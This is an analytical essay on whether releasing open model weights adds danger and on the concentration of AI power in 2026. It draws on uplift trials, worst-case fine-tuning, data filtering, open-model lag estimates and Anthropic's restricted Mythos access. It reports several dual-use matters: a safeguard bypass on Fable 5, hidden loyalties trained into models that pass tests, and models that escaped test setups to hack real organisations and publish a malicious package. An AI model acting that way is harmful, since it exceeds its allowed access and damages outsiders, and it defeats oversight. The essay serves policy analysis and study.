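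In July 2026 Suleyman backed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder, for the American AI industry to regulate itself. Self-regulation is much weaker than the government licences he wanted in 2023, and it would let the companies that hold the models set their own rules. By September he was again defending public regulation. "Regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word," he said, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*, and he wanted consumer groups, the public and Congress to join the industry in setting the standards.

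## Do released weights add danger that restricted access would prevent?

Suleyman judged the marginal risk of Llama 2 by comparing it with what was already on the web, while OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models in circulation. The same release can look harmless on one comparison and worrying on the other, so anyone who calls open weights dangerous or safe needs to say what they are comparing them with.

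### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a test. (Most of them were academics, though a few worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.) Someone who claims that open models make a particular crime easier should be able to answer six questions:

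1. What is the threat, who would carry it out, and with what resources?
2. How great is the risk already, without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. How much do open models add to the risk, given those defences?
5. How easily can defenders adapt to whatever is new?
6. What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it?

They applied the test to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left parts of it unanswered. None of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the danger, though their findings could still be right.

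Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. In the first, a criminal uses an open model to search for flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for this for years, and there was no evidence that a criminal had succeeded with an open model. Defenders could also search their own code first. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024. In the second case, somebody makes fake sexual images of a real person. An open image model can be fine-tuned on photographs of that person and run on a phone, and the images are very hard to stop from spreading. They found a considerable marginal risk in this case, so the test does not always favour openness.

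Restricted access would prevent only the extra danger a model poses when its weights are released instead of kept behind a hosted service. People who run released weights on their own machines can get round the safeguards, as the US standards agency NIST notes. But the safeguards on hosted models also sometimes fail, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

They acknowledge that the test does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Their conclusion about software flaws also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

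### What a novice gains in a laboratory

In biology, the fourth question is the hardest. Open models could already give accurate information about dangerous pathogens in 2024, but so could the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage in finding such information. Information may also not be the main obstacle, because someone who has read how to grow a virus still has to do the lab work.

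In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with a fully equipped laboratory but no scientific instructions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

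Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

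The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong, and novices could not tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it.

The low success rates also made the trial less informative than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The AI group also got further through the work, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so some might have finished with more time.

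The trial tested only closed AI models, with their safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. Its results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a novice would have gained by downloading an equally strong model and running it without filters. If that gain was small, restricting access to the models of mid-2025 could have prevented only a little harm by novices.

It is much weaker evidence about anyone else. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help an expert more. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not a worst-case estimate, since models, people's skill in using them, and the tools around them all improve. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

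### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They then played the attacker, training the larger version of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to become as good as possible at biology and hacking.

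They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models. In biology, it did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests and beat o3 by one point on the other. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above a DeepSeek model. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly helped with hacking, and neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

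OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach that level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss or better. OpenAI could therefore argue for release on the grounds that the model was not very dangerous and added little to what people could already download.

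This test was much more useful than counting how often the released version refuses, but it was imperfect. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so they may have underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. However, they also had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

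Özcan and colleagues object to the comparison itself, calling it a "moving target" because every new open model raises the baseline a developer uses to judge the next one. SecureBio helped with the tests, but OpenAI chose the threshold and made the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable evaluation.

### Leaving the danger out of the weights

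Amodei calls for guardrails that are harder to remove. The most promising answer so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that an attacker has less to uncover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained one model on ordinary data and others on data from which a filter had removed documents about biology that could help with weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers came from EleutherAI, which builds open models; the University of Oxford; and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents. Even the more elaborate filtering method used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

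The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge but much worse on questions related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material through fine-tuning. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

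That is a large improvement on a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and running them took only about 17 hours on two chips. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training data. The makers of the relatively harmless dataset they used spent more than $200,000 on it and its companion tests, and a dangerous one would need rarer expertise.

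A more basic weakness of the filter was that a filtered model could still use a scientific text containing the answer if someone supplied the text or connected the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could also find the text, so the model might add little. An additional safeguard reduced the problem, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied texts.

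It is also unclear how well the method will transfer to frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the models were too simple to plan a project or use tools. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability, possibly because the filtering was too mild.

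Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the work by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei cited. They added a small module of extra weights for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper mostly changes the virology module and often leaves the general weights alone. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

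They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and malicious fine-tuning did not easily restore the knowledge. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives sixteen versions of a model. The method also worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and deletion became more effective, relative to a model trained on everything, as the models grew.

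Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in its products. They measured how well their models predicted text on each subject, which does not directly show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. They have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. A simpler method, which adds small adapters to a filtered model, did about as well in their main experiments.

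If modules work in full-size models, a developer could publish a general model and give the virology module only to vetted laboratories. But a version without the cybersecurity module might have been no use to Hugging Face when it had to analyse an attack, so the developer would still have to decide who gets the dangerous modules.

### How far do open models trail?

Restricting access to a model is less useful if an equally capable open model soon appears, because the restriction then only delays access to those capabilities. Researchers estimate this delay by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open models do now.

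Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines results from many tests. AISI measures hacking skill with 70 short tasks and a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, has also assessed GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used.

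| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
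| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

AISI's range combines different results for two models. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. Open models seem to have more trouble catching up on long attacks, though AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

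The next lag could differ from all of these figures. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps equally fast. Epoch's October estimate is near the top of AISI's range, which could mean the gap has widened since April or only that the two organisations use different tests.

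A lag this short weakens the case for restriction, because a company that withholds a model delays the spread of its capabilities only by the months until someone releases an equal model. But that is the delay one company can achieve while others keep releasing weights. A rule that bound every developer could delay the spread much longer, which is why Amodei wants testing to be global.

A short lag between open models and the frontier also weakens the case against openness. A new release adds much to what criminals can already download only if it is more capable than existing open models, and a short lag limits how much more capable it can be.

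### What a head start buys

Even a gap of a few months might be valuable, depending on how fast defenders can work. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when people with access to the strongest closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The repair rates in this example are invented. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every *h* months. After a head start of *t* months, the share left is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). If software companies halve their weaknesses every 2 months, a 4-month head start leaves 25%. If halving the weaknesses in pandemic preparedness takes 36 months, the same head start leaves about 93%.

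| Head start | Weaknesses left if halving takes 2 months | Weaknesses left if halving takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 93% |
| 7 months | 9% | 87% |
| 10 months | 3% | 82% |

Delaying release therefore helps much more with software flaws than with pandemics. Defence against an engineered virus would take years, as Amodei argues, so a delay of a few months makes little difference. The pandemic planners would need six years to get down to the 25% that the software companies reach in four months. Would-be attackers still can't get the tool during the delay, but the world is hardly better prepared for a pandemic when the delay ends.

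In this example, software companies also lose the most when open models catch up faster. If the lag falls from 10 months to 4, they are left with eight times as many weaknesses, while the position in biology barely changes because it was already bad. Staged release, which gives defenders access first, makes good sense for hacking. But if a model would help someone start a pandemic, its developer would need to withhold that ability for years or leave it out of the weights.

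In real software, programmers keep adding new flaws, and some hospitals and small businesses never install the repairs. An attacker also needs only one flaw, so the remaining 25% may be enough for someone who wants to break into a particular company. The head start helps only defenders who can use the closed model.

### Lambert's reply to the Mythos alarm

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a few partners because of its skill at hacking, and some people argued that the world would not be ready for an equally strong open model. Nathan Lambert replied that week in his newsletter Interconnects with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He pointed out that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed.

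Lambert wants open models to trail closed ones. He calls a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it lets people see what the newest systems do while still allowing a useful open ecosystem. He also expects the best open models to fall further behind in general ability. On this view, a ban would be unnecessary because the lag already provides the caution its supporters want.

He adds that downloading such a model is much easier than running it, which he guesses would take about a hundred advanced chips and cost roughly $10,000 a day. That cost would exclude most teenagers but not a state or a well-funded criminal gang, and Lambert accepts that the best attackers would get better tools.

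Lambert's argument for delay depends on how long the delay is. He gave 6 months as a minimum, but three months later AISI estimated 4 to 7 months, a range mostly below that. He also suspected that hacking might be an exception to his forecast. Models can learn much of it from programming, for which there is plenty of public material, so he expected open models to stay fairly close to the frontier there.

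Lambert is more worried about hacking than he was about earlier dangers. He concedes that hacking may be a "red line" beyond which releasing a model is "morally grey", and says that image generators have already crossed one by making deepfakes easy. But he thought it was too early to stop open models, because outsiders knew little about what Mythos could do or how many flaws defenders could fix with it. He argued that strong open models would help outsiders find out, and that essential infrastructure should not depend on one private company's judgement.

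That is a good reason to give independent researchers access to Mythos, though it does not show that everybody needs the weights. Lambert's proposal is narrower than his headline suggests. He wants people to measure how well open models hack, and to monitor and perhaps regulate that ability if the models are keeping up and defenders are not. AISI's results suggest that open models are close to keeping up.

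### Do current tests understate the danger?

Most of the tests show what a model can do with today's tools, but released weights remain available while the tools improve. Somebody may later connect an old model to better software or fine-tune it on better data. AISI says its results probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards, which may withstand one attack and still fail against another.

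According to Özcan and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report, a UK-led review of the evidence, has warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. The warning is about future models, so Hong's trial does not refute it.

But tests can also exaggerate danger. Language models had already beaten experts on written biology tests when Hong and colleagues found that they gave novices little help in the lab. AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Anyone who adds a margin for dangers that tests miss should also allow for dangers that tests exaggerate, though the two errors may not be the same size.

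The more serious problem is that marginal risk can stay small at every release while total risk grows, because each developer can compare its model with those others have already published. Wallace and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute as well as marginal risk.

A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would stop this gradual climb if every leading developer kept to it, but would be of little use once one of them passed it. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and perhaps weights that only verified users can obtain. These standards would have to be in place before the first dangerous release.

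## What dangers come from keeping capability in a few hands?

If only verified users can obtain a dangerous model, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, most criminals will have to do without it. But whoever verifies users will also hold the strongest models. Critics of this arrangement worry about different dangers. The holder might use AI to seize political power or come to dominate the market. Customers who depend on one supplier can lose access overnight. A laboratory can also have an accident that harms outsiders who know nothing about it. Dependence and hidden accidents both caused trouble in 2026, while an AI-assisted seizure of power is still hypothetical.

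### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to take over a country has always needed many soldiers to carry out orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI can do their work, the plotters no longer need to persuade them.

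A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of people a plot needs could matter. Suppose each person whose help is essential has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing the plot, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all of them is then about 0.7% (0.99^500) if the plot needs 500 people and about 95% if it needs five.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a person or small group could seize power with AI. A head of state could have the army's AI systems built to obey him instead of the law. Executives or employees of an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into a model that behaves normally in tests, and the model might pass this loyalty on if it helps to build later ones. Or a small group could keep a model far better than anyone else's to itself and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

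Publishing the weights would end that group's exclusive access. It would also let outsiders search the model for a hidden loyalty, although they have no reliable way to find one in the weights. It would do much less to counter a drone army controlled by one man, because downloading the same model would not give citizens drones of their own.

### What Amodei says about companies like his own

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. AI would remove those limits. He fears a system with too few "fingers on the button", in which a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

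Amodei ranks the possible culprits by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that have large data centres but no frontier developers. AI companies come fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. They control data centres, train the best models and know most about using them. Some are also in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could use their products to "brainwash". But companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

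This last point is less reassuring if the company's models already work inside the state. Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence, and Anthropic supplies their intelligence and defence agencies for that reason. If a model that helps to run an army has the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors describe, the company behind it doesn't need an army of its own. Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is inadequate here, since it exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use huge amounts of computing without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. Such promises would be useful, but outsiders would need a way to check whether companies kept them. Sutskever and Brockman had the same problem in 2017, when they feared an "AGI dictatorship"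 and had only Musk's word that he did not want one.

A defender of open models could also use one of the essay's arguments to support giving everyone the model. Amodei writes that people can resist the tools of autocracy only if they have comparably powerful AI, and that even a stable balance between great powers could leave each free to repress its own people if they lack such AI. He does not conclude that everyone should have the model. He imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies working at once, and a citizen with one copy could not match that.

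### Market dominance

A company can dominate a market without wanting to rule, and the usual remedies are competition law and taxes. Amodei thinks AI could concentrate economic power far more than those remedies were designed to handle. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output in the Gilded Age, which would be roughly $600 billion today, and Musk's fortune had passed that by January 2026. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions.

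He believes this would eventually become a political danger. Governments have to listen to ordinary people partly because the economy needs their work. If AI does the work, ordinary people lose that leverage, while a few very rich people can buy influence. He also thinks AI companies are already reluctant to criticise the US government, because data centres account for so much of the country's growth that the companies' interests are now closely linked with the government's. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

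Open weights help here, because a good free model holds down the price of closed ones. They do not stop chip makers or data centre owners from getting rich, since running a free model still takes chips and data centres. They also do not help when a closed model is much better at something customers badly need, as Claude Mythos was at finding security flaws.

### Who got Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to a group of organisations it had chosen. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before other developers had similar models, which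 it expected within 6 to 12 months.

In early May The Next Web reported that the White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to admit roughly 70 more organisations. Schaefer (2026) recounts in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission had also been asking for access for weeks and had got only four or five meetings. European banks could not test their systems with a tool that their largest American competitors already had.

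In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations on this basis is sensible when access is scarce, since repairing widely used software protects everyone who uses it. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had been admitted or approved by then, at most 0.1 per cent of that number.

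| Date in 2026 | What happened to access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| April and May | Roughly 70 more have to wait | The White House |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
| 12 June | All customers lose the newer Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5 | The US government barred foreign nationals; Anthropic switched the models off for everyone |
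| 26 June | A set of American organisations may use Mythos 5 again | The US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic, once the government had lifted its order |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gets Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after negotiations with Brussels |

Large British banks were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos in mid-July. Harriet Rees, an adviser to the British government, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call, says government AI* that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of American banks. Indian companies were also missing from the first group given access. Their trade body reportedly complained that they maintain code used all over the world, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026). Some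 Indian organisations got access in June, but Anthropic did not name them.

The programme's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). This is good evidence that a head start can help defenders, at least those who receive it. However, Anthropic says checking and repairing the flaws now takes longer than finding them.

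### Access by tier

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three levels of access. Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks and look for weaknesses in systems they maintain. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a small number of organisations that test things like power grids and aircraft systems. Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government.

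Anthropic tested how much the access levels matter by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated hacking operations, five times each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Since the exercises simulate attacks, it is reasonable that the safeguards still blocked most of them under Defense Access. But the same model can be useless or very powerful for this work depending on what access its developer grants, so whoever reviews the applications decides who can test their own defences realistically.

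OpenAI has divided access in a similar way. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. The companies differed most clearly in how they treated Europe. OpenAI was already sharing an earlier hacking model with EU authorities in May, when its executive George Osborne said that laboratories "shouldn’t be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". According to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*, ENISA received Astra about a week after launch but waited five months after the first Mythos announcement for Anthropic's model. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Washington opposed wider access to Mythos for part of that time. That opposition also shows that whether a company shares a model may depend on a government's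 permission.

### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use and Mythos has fewer. On 12 June, the company received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. It had no reliable way to immediately check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), around 100 American organisations had reportedly regained access to Mythos a few days earlier.

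The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government later said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's abilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, identifies the partner as Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

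Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back, so its account needs some independent support. It says that government testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and it admits that the filter also blocks harmless programming work more often.

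If Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7, the suspension kept very little from criminals, while Anthropic's customers lost a product they had started to use. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models all stayed online and most customers could go back to one for a fortnight. A suspension would be much worse for a hospital or a bank that had built its work around something only one model could do.

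A second supplier would not necessarily have helped. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Competing American companies must all obey Washington, so a foreign customer who buys from two of them is less protected than it seems. In its July letter, the industry called a few closed models "single points of failure", and in this case the possible point of failure was a government. Rees suggested that Britain build its own models and also develop relationships with AI companies in China and France. Downloaded weights offer stronger protection, though a government can still forbid companies within its borders to use them.

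The suspension is also awkward for Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic repeated that view in its statement on the day of the order, but said the decision should follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts. He would probably say the events of June show what happens without such a process. His critics can answer that a government with the power to block models may use it without following one.

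### Accidents inside the laboratory

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. The news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic had set the tests up wrongly. The models were supposed to attack practice targets but could reach the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

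Anthropic deserves credit for looking for accidents and publishing what it found. But it looked only after OpenAI had disclosed its own accident, so it is hard to say how many others remain undiscovered because nobody has looked for them.

As in OpenAI's case, the evidence was in the company's records, not in the weights, so requiring companies to report accidents would help potential victims more than open release would. This requirement only works when the company notices the accident, so someone outside the company may also need the right to inspect its records.

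### Who can train, run and use a model?

Defenders of open weights often say that they spread power. How far this is true depends on what people can do with a model.

| Activity | What it requires | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Vast computing, data and expert staff | Little, apart from giving rivals something to study and fine-tune |
| Running one | The weights and enough chips to hold them | Any company or state with the chips can do it |
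| Using one | An account, or a computer of one's own for small models | People can choose between hosts, and no single developer can bar them |

Kimi K3 shows the difference between owning a model's weights and being able to run them. It has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the file is about 1.4 terabytes. A common type of data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the file takes at least 18 of them. Less compressed versions need 35 processors at 8 bits per weight and 70 at 16 bits.

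The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. These processors usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum at 4 bits is three servers, or 24 processors, which leaves about half a terabyte free. Lambert guesses that a hundred advanced chips cost $10,000 a day, or $100 each. At that rough rate, 24 would cost $2,400 a day, or nearly $900,000 a year. A university department or a medium-sized company might be able to afford this, but almost no individual could.

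A hosting company can spread the cost by running the model once for many customers. If a thousand customers could share those 24 processors, each would pay $2.40 a day before the host's profit. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer turned away by one can go to another or later move the work in-house. This is an advantage over a closed model, and probably the biggest one open weights offer. But customers still depend on the hosts, and some of the largest are cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that were already powerful before anyone released a model.

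Sharing the weights widely also does not equalize how many copies each group can run. A government with 240,000 processors could run ten thousand installations of Kimi K3 for every one run by a group with 24 processors. This difference matters little to a company that wants help with its accounts, but it matters a great deal if someone tries to seize power, because the side with more processors could have far more AI at work even if everyone has the same model.

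Training is even more concentrated, as Li complains on behalf of universities. Developers can also stop releasing weights. Meta's Llama family had made it the best-known American supplier of open weights, but in April 2026 the company replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release. People who had downloaded a Llama model could keep using it, but they could no longer expect to be able to download its successor, and an old model becomes less useful every few months as better ones come out.

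Meta has not given up open weights altogether. It signed the industry letter in July and released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August. But Meta decides which models users get, and it could change its mind next year. Bostrom's remark about OpenAI applies here too, since a policy that a company can reverse at will is not much of a commitment. Releasing a model's weights disperses that model permanently, but the few organisations that can train future models still control their supply.

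### Could outsiders check a closed developer?

If open weights leave training concentrated anyway, it may be better to put developers under outside control through legal limits on use, audits of their laboratories, and decisions shared among several independent bodies. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such measures. They want rules that stop AI from helping with a coup whoever gives the order, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one part of government. None of this requires publishing the weights, so it would not help the criminals and terrorists whom Amodei worries about.

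This is a good reply in principle. It also addresses dangers that open weights do not, since an inspector with a right to the records could have asked about Anthropic's tests in May. How convincing the reply is in practice depends on whether such inspectors exist and what they are allowed to see.

Some did by late 2026. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious accidents but does not require outside evaluation. TecnoAndroid reports that since 2 August the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to models that pose a systemic risk. It treats the tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as one of the first uses of this power. But AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes a negotiation that ended when Anthropic agreed, so it is unclear whether the law secured the access.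 Either way, ENISA began testing the model about three months after Anthropic released it to its partners.

The June suspension led Anthropic to promise the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. Anthropic will also lend the testers staff and computing power. These commitments are useful, but they are voluntary and leave the testers partly dependent on the company. And because the tests examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, they would not reveal whether an executive was using the model in-house for his own ends.

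The checks on dependence are even weaker. Rohit Dhawan, another adviser to the British government, suggested in July that financial regulators could supervise AI companies as "critical" suppliers, as they were about to do with four American cloud providers. Such supervision could make a bank's supplier prepare for breakdowns, but regulators could not have used it to get the US government to lift its order sooner.

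That order is also the best example of how hard it is to create a check that isn't itself a concentration of power. The US government was the only outside body that could stop Anthropic in 2026, and it did so at once, by letter, without giving detailed reasons. The government also helps decide who gets the most powerful version of Claude. Amodei considers democratic governments a greater danger than AI companies, so by his own ranking, the more dangerous of the two holds the main check on Anthropic. Courts, legislatures, and foreign agencies with their own legal right to test the same models could limit the government's power. ENISA's access is a first step towards that kind of foreign check, but it can examine Mythos 5 only while the model stays switched on.
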